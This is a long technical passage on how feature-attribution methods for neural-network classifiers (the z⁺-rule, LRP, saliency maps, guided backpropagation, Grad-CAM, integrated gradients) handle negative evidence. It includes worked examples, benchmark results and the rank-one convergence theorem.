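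In contrast, Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly and produced maps full of fine speckle. They don't report the percentage of correct signs, so it is hard to say how poor the predictions were. But for a network like this, dropping the minus signs may remove a good deal of noise along with the information.

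### "Not good but funny"

One of the networks trained on film reviews was almost linear. Each word contributed about the same amount whatever the context, so a simple sum of the words' contributions models such a network reasonably well. All the methods gave the same scores for this network.

Suppose that "good" adds 3 to the score for "positive review", "funny" adds 2 and "not" subtracts 4. The review "not good but funny" gets a score of 1. With each word as an input of 1, the three maps are:

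| Word | Gradient × input | Absolute gradient | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| funny | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The z⁺ map looks as if the classifier had overlooked the word "not", so someone checking for that fault would wrongly report it. The saliency map correctly marks "not" as the most influential word, but it would look the same if the classifier had learned to treat "not" as praise.

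### Removing inputs in order of their scores

Many tests of attribution methods remove inputs from the highest score to the lowest and watch the class score. The faster it falls, the better the method does. Here is the review under two orders of removal:

| Words removed | Order by signed score (good, funny, not) | Order by absolute score (not, good, funny) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | −2 | 5 |
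| Two | −4 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

Removing words in order of signed score does much better than removing them in order of absolute score, because the absolute order starts with the main evidence against the class. A saliency map would therefore do badly on this test, even though it identifies the most influential word.

The z⁺-rule ranks these three words in the same order as the signed scores do, so dropping the minus sign doesn't hurt its result. It could do worse on a longer review, because it gives zero both to words that count against the class and to words that have no effect, so it can't rank them against each other. A good result on this kind of test is generally poor evidence that a map without negative scores captures everything important.

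Retraining the network after removing pixels changes what the test measures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced such a test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, retrained the network from scratch on the modified images, and measured its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. Lower accuracy meant that the method had found more of the useful information.

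The reason for retraining was that a network does badly on damaged pictures simply because it has never seen any. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures still reached 63.53%.

These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels in two other datasets:

| Ranking of the pixels | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
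|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Signed gradient | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad (average of signed gradients) | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (average of squared gradients) | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradients) | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The signed gradient did worse than a random ranking. One reason is that a signed ranking puts pixels with large negative gradients last, so they remain in the images used to train the new network. In the example of the review, "not" would be the last word removed, and a retrained classifier could still use it. Hooker and colleagues write that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one, and that the size of the gradient may be a better guide to importance than its sign.

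Dropping the sign by squaring accounts for only a small part of the difference in the table. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient without averaging over noisy copies, the ranking was only slightly better than random. They could not fully explain why squaring and averaging together worked so well.

VarGrad also does well, although it subtracts the average gradient before squaring, so a pixel with a large and perfectly steady gradient scores zero. Both successful methods mark pixels where the gradient is large in many noisy copies of the image, often with changing sign. Hooker and colleagues also noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a compact region probably destroys more information than removing scattered pixels, whatever the signs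 of the gradients.

One weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the scores. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. If removing pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, the network may still recognize the bird from that shape.

### Three treatments of negative scores

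Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, compared leaving negative scores as they are, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values. They used artificial data for which they knew the relevant inputs. Each example was a row of values, some feeding AND, OR and XOR gates and others having no effect on the answer. All of an AND gate's inputs are needed to explain a "true" output, but one false input is enough to explain a "false" output.

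They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 such datasets and applied 14 attribution methods. A method failed on an example if it scored a needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. For each method, they kept the treatment that led to the fewest failures:

| Best treatment | Methods |
|---|---|
| As it is | Three variants of LRP for transformers, attention, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP-IQ |
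| Cut to zero | Standard LRP, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, feature permutation |
| Absolute value | Integrated gradients, deconvolution, guided Grad-CAM |

No treatment was best for every method. The first row is also weaker evidence for keeping the sign than it seems, because attention weights and Grad-CAM scores are never negative.

The three methods that did best with absolute values also had the lowest failure rates of all 14 when both classes counted equally, at 26% to 32%, though DeepLIFT with negative scores set to zero nearly matched the worst of the three. Absolute values help when a needed input has a large negative score. If a needed input scores −3 and an irrelevant one scores 0.1, the method passes with absolute values but fails with the original scores or with negative scores set to zero. If the −3 is instead noise on the irrelevant input, taking the absolute value can cause a failure.

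Setting negative scores to zero after they are computed can create ties between inputs but never reverses their order. Any difference in test results between these scores and the originals must therefore come from how the test counts ties, so comparing those two rows is less informative than testing absolute values.

The test also doesn't measure direction. An input is either needed or not, and a method gets no credit for showing which answer the input supported. The results therefore show that integrated gradients did best with absolute values at finding the inputs that mattered, which is what saliency maps were designed to do. Even with absolute values, it failed on about a quarter of the examples. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that no method gave fully trustworthy scores in any of their scenarios.

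### Putting the gradient's sign back

A more controlled comparison changes nothing in the method except the sign. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) made this comparison with their own method, ERIG, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Like integrated gradients, ERIG moves in small steps from a black image to the input. At each step, it divides the change in the class score among the pixels, using weights that are never negative and grow with the square of each pixel's gradient.

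ERIG's scores were already signed before the experiment. When the class score falls during a step, every pixel receives a negative share, so a pixel with most of its weight on such steps ends up with a negative total. Squaring removes the direction of each pixel's gradient, so all the pixels get the same sign at any one step, even if some of them were pushing the score the other way.

For the small neuron, the output rises steadily from 0 to 5 as the input moves to (2, 1, 2). With the paper's usual setting, ERIG gives scores of 4.02, 0.76 and 0.22, so x₂ gets a positive score even though ERIG is a signed method. The variant tested by Myana and colleagues multiplies each weight by the sign of the pixel's gradient, which changes the scores to 4.02, −0.76 and 0.22. This gives x₂ the expected sign, but the scores add up to 3.48 instead of 5.

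They compared the two versions on six image classifiers:

| Measure | ERIG | With the gradient's sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (IoU) | 0.11–0.16 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Share of pixels marked correctly | 0.60–0.71 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Confidence as the highest-scoring pixels return | 0.41–0.73 | 0.31–0.44 |

IoU is the area shared by the marked region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. The signed variant improved this overlap but did worse on nearly every other measure. It was worse at finding pixels that affect the output, and its maps were noisier. Slight changes to the image also altered its maps more, by a factor of 2 to 7 on two of the networks and roughly 10 to 200 on the others. Part of the reason is that the sign jumps from −1 to 1 as the gradient crosses zero, however small the gradient is.

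Myana and colleagues argue that the overlap is better because pixels on the object tend to push the score in a consistent direction along the path, while the effects of background pixels keep changing direction and cancel out.

The second row of the table fits this explanation badly. If the background cancelled out, fewer background pixels should be marked by mistake, but the share of correctly marked pixels fell on every network. The marked regions must have grown, taking in more of the object and even more of the background, for both the overlap and the total number of errors to rise. A useless map that marked the entire picture at half of the brightness thresholds and nothing at the other half would get exactly 0.5 in the second row, and an IoU of 0.17 if the object filled a third of the picture. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger regions and not from better-placed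 scores.

The losses support the view that the sign of a single gradient in a large network is unreliable, which agrees with what Ancona and colleagues found on Inception V3. They do not support removing the minus signs from a finished map, and Myana and colleagues say that the sign of the final score is meaningful.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Some benchmarks remove negative scores before making any comparison. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 pictures of coloured solids and about 140,000 questions, such as "What material is the small cyan sphere made of?" Since they knew which object each question was about, they could measure how much of the relevance fell on it.

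One of their measures divides the relevance on the object by the total relevance. With negative scores, this ratio can exceed 100%. If x₁ of the small neuron were the object and the other two inputs were background, gradient × input would put 6/5, or 120%, of the relevance on the object. Setting negative scores to zero before the test changes the result to 86%, and taking absolute values changes it to 67%, so the same explanation can rate very differently depending on how its negative scores are handled.

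There was no agreed way to turn the scores for three colour channels into one non-negative number, so Arras and colleagues tried ten, including some that set negative values to zero. They reported the best result for each method and each measure. This shows each method at its best, but a user might not choose the best-scoring treatment for a new picture, where the right answer is unknown. The benchmark also can't reward a correct negative score, because an object that counts against the answer is outside the region that should light up.

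Yang and Kim's measures have a similar problem. They rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 and reward a method for scoring the pasted object lower than the scenery it covers, on the grounds that the object matters less for recognising the scene. But in most of their pictures the object lowered the network's confidence. A saliency map that shows a pasted dog as bright because changing its pixels would strongly affect the score is counted as a false positive, while a z⁺ map that leaves the dog dark passes. The test treats evidence against the class as unimportant, and a reader is likely to misread the z⁺ map in the same way.

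### Evidence from features that are absent

Some negative evidence cannot appear in a map of the picture. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a feature if adding the feature to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network might recognise an Irish setter partly because the image contains no spaniel's snout. Even a signed method cannot mark that snout, because it is not in the photograph.

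They solve this by explaining the setter score on photographs of other dogs. The spaniel's snout is then present and should get a negative score. This works only with a signed method, since neither a saliency map nor the z⁺-rule would show that the snout lowers the score.

Hesse and colleagues tested this on a small network that detects whether a picture contains a green pixel. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had positive weights for red and blue and a negative weight for green. For a picture without green, integrated gradients explained this output by highlighting only the red and blue pixels, which carried no information about the answer. For a picture with a green pixel, the method gave that pixel a negative score, which revealed the rule the network actually used.

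To see whether large networks do the same thing, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that strongly activates the unit | Patch that gives the unit its lowest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
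| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, a suppressing patch removed most of the activation, while a random patch removed about a tenth. This is good evidence that negative evidence is common inside these networks. The effect is less clear in ViT-B/16, where even the patch that should have raised the activation lowered it slightly.

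The experiment measures internal units, not class scores. To link these units to classes, Hesse and colleagues rely on examples, such as a unit that responds to border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. They saw this pattern in many units and think it helps the network separate similar classes.

They also found a case where overlooking the absence of a feature would have hidden a fault. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, they added a coloured patch to every benign image and to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images relied almost entirely on the patch. It classified nearly all new images without patches as malignant, and its average accuracy over the two classes was 51%.

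The usual repair is to penalise the network during training if the patch gets a high score for the correct class. This raised the accuracy on images without patches to 77%, but when Hesse and colleagues put patches on malignant images, the network recognised only 17% of them. It had stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used it as evidence against "malignant", as the negative scores for "malignant" on benign images showed. A map made with the z⁺-rule could have left the patch dark and made the repair look successful.

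Penalising the patch's score for both classes raised accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained without any patches. With the penalty, the network also recognised 43% of malignant images with patches, up from 17%. It recognised 88% of malignant images without a patch, so the patch still had a considerable effect.

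## What happens when only positive relevance passes through many layers

Within one layer, the z⁺-rule hides inputs that count against the class. When a method repeats the rule over many layers, the final map also becomes nearly independent of the class it explains. Sixt and colleagues used VGG-16 to make two maps of the same picture, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the absolute differences between them added up to only 0.000371.

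A map that looks the same for a cat and a dog can't show why the network preferred one over the other. The maps look the same because of a property of non-negative numbers, and layers of two neurons are enough to demonstrate it.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose neuron A receives weighted inputs of 7 and 3 from the two neurons below it, and neuron B receives 2 and 3 from the same two. The z⁺-rule sends 70% of A's relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, and it splits B's relevance 40% to 60%. These shares form a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Each column contains one upper neuron's shares and adds up to 1, so the layer conserves relevance.

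A signed rule can conserve relevance too. Suppose neuron A receives weighted inputs of 3 and −1, and neuron B receives −2 and 7. Dividing each weighted input by its neuron's total gives the rows (1.5, −0.4) and (−0.5, 1.4), where the first column is for A and the second is for B. These columns also add up to 1.

Now let one class put all its relevance on A and another class put all of it on B, and let every layer below use the same matrix. The gap in the table is the difference between the two classes' scores for the first neuron:

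| Layers passed | z⁺-rule, class A | z⁺-rule, class B | Gap | Signed rule, class A | Signed rule, class B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 | (1.50, −0.50) | (−0.40, 1.40) | 1.90 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | (2.45, −1.45) | (−1.16, 2.16) | 3.61 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 | (14.20, −13.20) | (−10.56, 11.56) | 24.76 |

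The non-negative matrix multiplies the gap by 0.3 at each layer, and the signed matrix multiplies it by 1.9. After five layers, the z⁺-rule gives both classes nearly the same map, about 57% and 43%. Conservation doesn't prevent this, since every pair of scores in the table adds up to 1.

The two matrices describe different layers. The layer with the non-negative matrix has no negative weighted inputs, so a signed rule would give the same shares there and produce maps that also converge. In the other layer, A and B each have only one positive input. The z⁺-rule would send all of A's relevance to one lower neuron and all of B's to the other, so their maps would stay different. This rarely happens in fully connected layers of real networks, because two neurons with hundreds of inputs almost always have some positive inputs in common.

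### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of the example. If a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit and the matrices' sizes stay bounded, their product converges to a matrix of rank one, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when no lower neuron receives relevance from both of the corresponding upper neurons, as when A and B each have a single, different positive input.

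In a matrix of rank one, every column is a multiple of the same column c, so the matrix times any vector is also a multiple of c. In a heatmap, c is the pattern of bright and dark pixels, and the multiple is the overall brightness. The backward pass starts at the output, so a different class, or different weights in the layers near the output, changes only the vector that the matrix multiplies. This can make the whole map brighter or darker, or turn it negative if the class score is negative, but the pattern stays the same. Rescaling the map for display then removes the difference in brightness.

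The proof compares the angles between the columns of the product. Each additional layer replaces these columns with mixtures of them. If all the proportions are non-negative, a mixture lies between the columns that went into it, so the largest angle can't grow, and the conditions of the theorem ensure that it shrinks to zero. A mixture with negative proportions can lie outside the old columns, which is how the signed matrix moves the two classes apart.

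A real network has a finite number of layers, so it can only approach this limit, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolutional filter as covering a single location. Non-negative chains converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications their columns were identical except for rounding errors. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly, and chains with small enough negative entries still converged.

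The simplification matters because convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones. Two distant neurons in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. If each filter covers a single location, the matrix product fixes the mixture of channels at each location, but the relative brightness of different locations can still change. 3 × 3 filters overlap, so convergence spreads across the image from layer to layer. It can spread far in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 locations.

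### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet validation images to see whether trained networks come close enough to the limit for it to matter.

For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The z⁺-rule and the other converging methods scored very close to 1. Methods that did not converge scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

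They also replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had introduced this test, along with a version that randomises only one layer at a time. The reasoning is that the weights contain what the network has learned, so a map that ignores them is useless for finding faults. Maps made with the z⁺-rule stayed almost the same even after the random weights had reached the convolutional layers. Some maps changed sign entirely, so the researchers also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity. Similarly, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that a bird's shape remains visible in a map made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) after several blocks of VGG-16 have random weights.

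In their third test, they randomised the relevance instead of the weights. They fed two random vectors into the backward pass at an upper layer and measured the cosine similarity of the results further down. A similarity of 1 means that both results point in the same direction. With five vectors per image, this gave 1,000 paths through each network. Every method that changes the rules of backpropagation reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the signed rule that is equivalent to gradient × input. Even in a small network with six layers, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

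In convolutional layers, they calculated the cosine similarity separately at each location. A value near 1 shows that the mixture of channels at that location no longer depends on the starting vector, but the relative brightness of the locations could still depend on it. The comparison between classes is therefore better evidence that the whole map stays the same.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that this went largely unnoticed partly because most pictures in the usual datasets contain one kind of object, so a map that always highlights the object looks right. They add that when a map looks wrong, people can easily blame the network, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Sixt and colleagues also accept that the problem may not matter much in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and the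 scans contain little conflicting evidence.

Sixt and Landgraf point out that the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends using few fully connected layers, because relevance can otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept on the way back. The theorem would lead us to expect this, since fully connected layers converge fastest.

### Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad

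Three other methods drop negative signals during the backward pass, but they do so at the ReLUs and not when dividing relevance among the inputs. Apart from this step, they work like ordinary backpropagation, as Simonyan and colleagues had already noted about DeconvNet in 2013. The methods differ in what they require before a signal can pass backwards through a ReLU:

| Method | Condition for the signal to pass |
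|---|---|
| Gradient | The neuron's sum was positive in the forward pass |
| DeconvNet | The backward signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | Both are positive |
| RectGrad | The neuron's activation times the backward signal exceeds a threshold |

For the small neuron y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃), let x₁ = max(0, p − q) and x₂ = max(0, r), with p = 3, q = 1 and r = 1. The derivatives for p, q and r are 3, −3 and −2. Guided backpropagation gives 3, −3 and 0, because the signal of −2 stops at the ReLU of x₂. The score for q is still negative because the backward pass has no ReLU after the last multiplication by the weights. These methods can therefore give negative scores, but they lose negative evidence that has to pass back through a ReLU. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) gives the same warning about guided backpropagation and DeconvNet.

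The rank-one theorem does not cover these methods, because cutting off part of the signal is not a matrix multiplication. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a different reason why the maps from these methods ignore the class. They first prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whatever the class.

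This happens because a random filter that responds to a patch of an image tends to resemble that patch slightly. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters with nonnegative weights, so the slight resemblances accumulate into a copy of the patch. Ordinary backpropagation uses weights of both signs, so the resemblances cancel and leave random noise, which is an appropriate result for an untrained network. DeconvNet also gives noise in this simple network, but it reproduces the image once the network has a max-pooling layer, because pooling mostly selects filters that responded.

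The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network has to match the whole image at once. In their experiments, 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse copy than 64 small convolutional filters, although the fully connected network worked on a reduced image.

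Training changes which parts of the image appear in the map. The first layers learn to respond to edges, so guided backpropagation reproduces the edges and leaves out plain surfaces. Nie and colleagues found that the maps from VGG-16 looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights. When they imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", the saliency map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed.

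They also compared the maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the other two methods. This was also true of an untrained VGG-16, which has learned nothing about any class, so a large distance between two saliency maps is not enough to show that each highlights the right pixels for its class.

Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code for the 2018 sanity checks that had made guided backpropagation look even worse than it is. The bug kept the method's maps identical when they should have changed as the random weights reached the early layers. In the corrected test, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produce relatively high-resolution maps but do not discriminate between classes.

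### Positive-only methods and their signed counterparts

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, isolated the effect of the sign by comparing each method with a version that lets negative signals through. They used VGG-16 and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. For each photograph, they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class, and calculated the rank correlation between descriptions of the edges in the two maps:

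| Positive-only version | Correlation | Signed counterpart | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | 0.99 | Same rule without the preference for positive weights | 0.59 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | Plain gradients | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | RectGrad with large negative signals let through | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values before summing | 0.69 | Grad-CAM | 0.03 |

With the same network and photographs, changing only how the sign is treated makes a large difference in each row, which is good evidence that the sign matters.

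The result for Grad-CAM shows that the order of the steps matters. Suppose that, at one location, three feature maps contribute 6, −2 and 1 to one class and −6, 2 and −1 to a second class. Standard Grad-CAM first adds the contributions, giving 5 and −5, and its final ReLU then turns the −5 into 0, so the location is bright for the first class and dark for the second. Taking absolute values before adding gives 9 for both classes. The correlations support Selvaraju and colleagues' decision to give little weight to a similar variant's slightly better localisation.

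The variant gets worse further from the output. When Khakzar and colleagues applied it to earlier layers of VGG-16, the correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.99. The maps had sharp outlines, which a user could mistake for a more detailed explanation. Two published methods also remove signs before adding. Grad-CAM++ applies a ReLU to the derivatives and had a correlation of 0.37 at the last convolutional layer. FullGrad, which sums absolute values from every layer, had a correlation of 0.48. Both correlations are well above standard Grad-CAM's 0.03 but far below the variant's in earlier layers.

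Khakzar and colleagues also used photographs with several kinds of object to check whether the brightest pixel lay on the object of the class being explained. They then repeated the test using only the map for the highest-scoring class, whichever object they were looking for. If a method really makes different maps for different classes, its accuracy should fall:

| Method | A map for each class | One map for all classes |
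|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Signed counterpart of the z⁺-rule | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Plain gradients | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values before summing | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.1% | 48.9% |

Making a separate map for each class improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for the z⁺-rule, about seven points for plain gradients and the signed rule, and 25 points for Grad-CAM. The signed methods also often pointed to the same object for every class. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that maps which change with the class are not necessarily class-sensitive, and that their signed versions also seem to fail on many images. They note that Nie and colleagues viewed gradients more favourably, and leave the disagreement to future work.

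Letting negative signals through therefore removes one cause of identical maps, but it doesn't guarantee that a map will separate the classes. Some of the change in the signed maps may also be noise.

### Why saliency maps avoid the convergence

Gradient saliency maps also contain no negative scores, but the method takes absolute values only after the backward pass. During the pass, it multiplies by the network's actual weights, including the negative ones. These weights can make the scores for two classes differ, and some of that difference remains in the absolute values.

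The same thing happens in the two-neuron example. After two layers, the absolute values of the signed scores are 2.45 and 1.45 for class A, and 1.16 and 2.16 for class B. The first neuron is therefore brighter than the second for class A but dimmer for class B. Under the z⁺-rule, it is brighter for both classes.

Taking absolute values still hides part of the difference between the classes. After five layers, the signed scores of the two classes are almost exact opposites, but their absolute values are 14.20 and 13.20 for one class and 10.56 and 11.56 for the other, so the two maps look similar. The example exaggerates this effect because it uses the same matrix in every layer, but it shows that a method can pass back different signals for two classes and still produce nearly the same map for both.

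### Flaws in the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that randomisation tests are a poor way to rank attribution methods. Some of them, including Montavon, developed LRP and deep Taylor decomposition.

Tests disagree about which methods are best. One test, using 1,000 ImageNet images and networks such as ResNet-50, replaced the highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation does worse than all three in tests that randomise the weights. At least one of the LRP variants passes back negative relevance, so the z⁺-rule does not explain all of this success.

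The disagreement may arise because noisy maps score well on the randomisation test. SSIM depends on how strongly the pixels of two maps vary together, and independent random maps do not vary together. A method that assigned a random number to each pixel would therefore get one of the best possible results. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they may do well for the same reason.

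Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers' weights leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should show it as dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly change the class scores. In ResNet-34, they found that the scores before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated.

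Binder and colleagues prove that weak activations are unlikely to outweigh strong ones under random weights. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more when the stronger group's contribution is positive. Even a faithful map should therefore keep some of its pattern when the weights are randomized.

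Dropping the sign can also distort the randomisation test. If randomisation changes a pixel's score from 3 to −3, the score's sign has reversed, but its absolute value is the same. Integrated gradients failed the 2018 sanity checks, which used maps without signs, but Binder and colleagues report that it passes when the test keeps the signs.

The choice of task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks on images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different for an untrained network. A method can pass such a test without following the class score through the last layers, because networks trained to recognise digits and networks trained to recognise shapes also differ in their lower layers. *Investigating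 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights, but by the noise argument a strong reaction is not a sign of quality.

These objections count against using SSIM to rank methods, and against treating a big change in the map as proof that it is faithful. Researchers still do the latter. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the network from the top, finds that its maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model uses, although maps made of random numbers would have changed as much.

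The objections do not apply to the comparison between classes, because that comparison leaves the trained network unchanged. Noise may explain why gradient maps differ so much between classes, but not why maps made with the z⁺-rule are almost identical. The reply also does not contradict the rank-one theorem. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the model's parameters should change the explanation. They propose using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to choose between methods that pass.

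Their blurring test also does not establish whether the maps are class-sensitive. It measures whether a map highlights the regions that matter for a prediction, so a method that gave every class the same map could do well if that map covered the main object.

### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

The best results for positive-only relevance come from Arras and colleagues' pictures of coloured solids. The table gives the average share of relevance on the object that the question was about, for simple questions that the network answered correctly and with each method at its best setting:

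| Method | Share on the object | Share when the object is large |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule, with the zᴮ-rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The best-performing combination was the one recommended for images in deep Taylor decomposition. Using a signed rule in every layer performed very poorly. Grad-CAM, which had done well in randomisation tests, ranked last. Deep Taylor decomposition's lead over the gradient shrank from 0.36 to 0.09 for large objects, so much of its advantage was in locating small ones.

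Arras and colleagues saw no harm from convergence to rank one in their 12-layer network, and suggested that it might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers. They also thought that researchers had slightly overstated the need for maps to differ between classes. An ordinary image classifier detects all the important features and combines them into class scores only at the end, so similar maps for different classes would not be surprising.

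Sixt and colleagues had found almost complete convergence after only six layers in a small network, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about depth. The argument about shared features is more convincing for the lower layers. But if the last layer gives the same feature a positive weight for one class and a negative weight for another, an explanation of the two scores should reflect the difference.

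Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment to find out what affected the maps. They trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and used the z⁺-rule to make maps for 1,000 cases. For each case, they compared the map for the correct answer with the map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". They also made a map for a different question about the same picture. There was no visible difference between the maps for the correct and wrong answers, but the map for the different question highlighted other parts of the picture.

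The network's design explains how the z⁺-rule can highlight the right object without depending on the answer. Convolutional layers reduce the picture to an 8 × 8 grid of locations. The network then forms every pair of locations and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations in the next layers, which the z⁺-rule uses to divide the relevance. As a result, pairs that match the question can receive more relevance, whichever answer the user wants to explain.

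The benchmark is good evidence that positive-only relevance can locate the part of the picture that a question is about, so the maps can be useful despite the rank-one theorem. But it doesn't show that the maps explain the answer, because they stay the same when the answer changes. Highlighting the same place for different answers can still be reasonable. If the question is about an object's shape, the evidence for "sphere" and the evidence against "cube" lie on the same object, so a map of where the evidence is could highlight that object for both answers. But the map can't show which answer the evidence supports.

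This limits what a user can check with such a map. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of someone retraining a network's last layers for a new task, or altering them so that the network answers "sphere" when it should answer "cube". The network's answers would change, but a map made with the z⁺-rule would still highlight the same object and show no sign of the change.

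## Rules that let negative relevance back in

Maps made with the z⁺-rule barely change when a user asks about a different class, because every layer passes back only non-negative shares of relevance. Researchers have tried to fix this with several rules that let negative relevance through. These rules differ in how much negative relevance they allow and in which layers, but under many of them the last layers still have little influence on the map.

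### LRP-αβ and LRP-γ

The small neuron, y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃) at (2, 1, 2), has weighted inputs of 6, −2 and 1 and an output of 5. LRP-αβ shares relevance among the positive and the negative weighted inputs separately:

R_i = R · (α · z_i⁺ / Σ z_k⁺ − β · z_i⁻ / Σ z_k⁻)

R is the neuron's relevance. z_i⁺ is the weighted input if positive and zero otherwise, and z_i⁻ is the size of the weighted input if negative and zero otherwise. Relevance is conserved when α − β = 1, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule. The most common signed setting, α = 2 and β = 1, gives scores of 8.57, −5 and 1.43.

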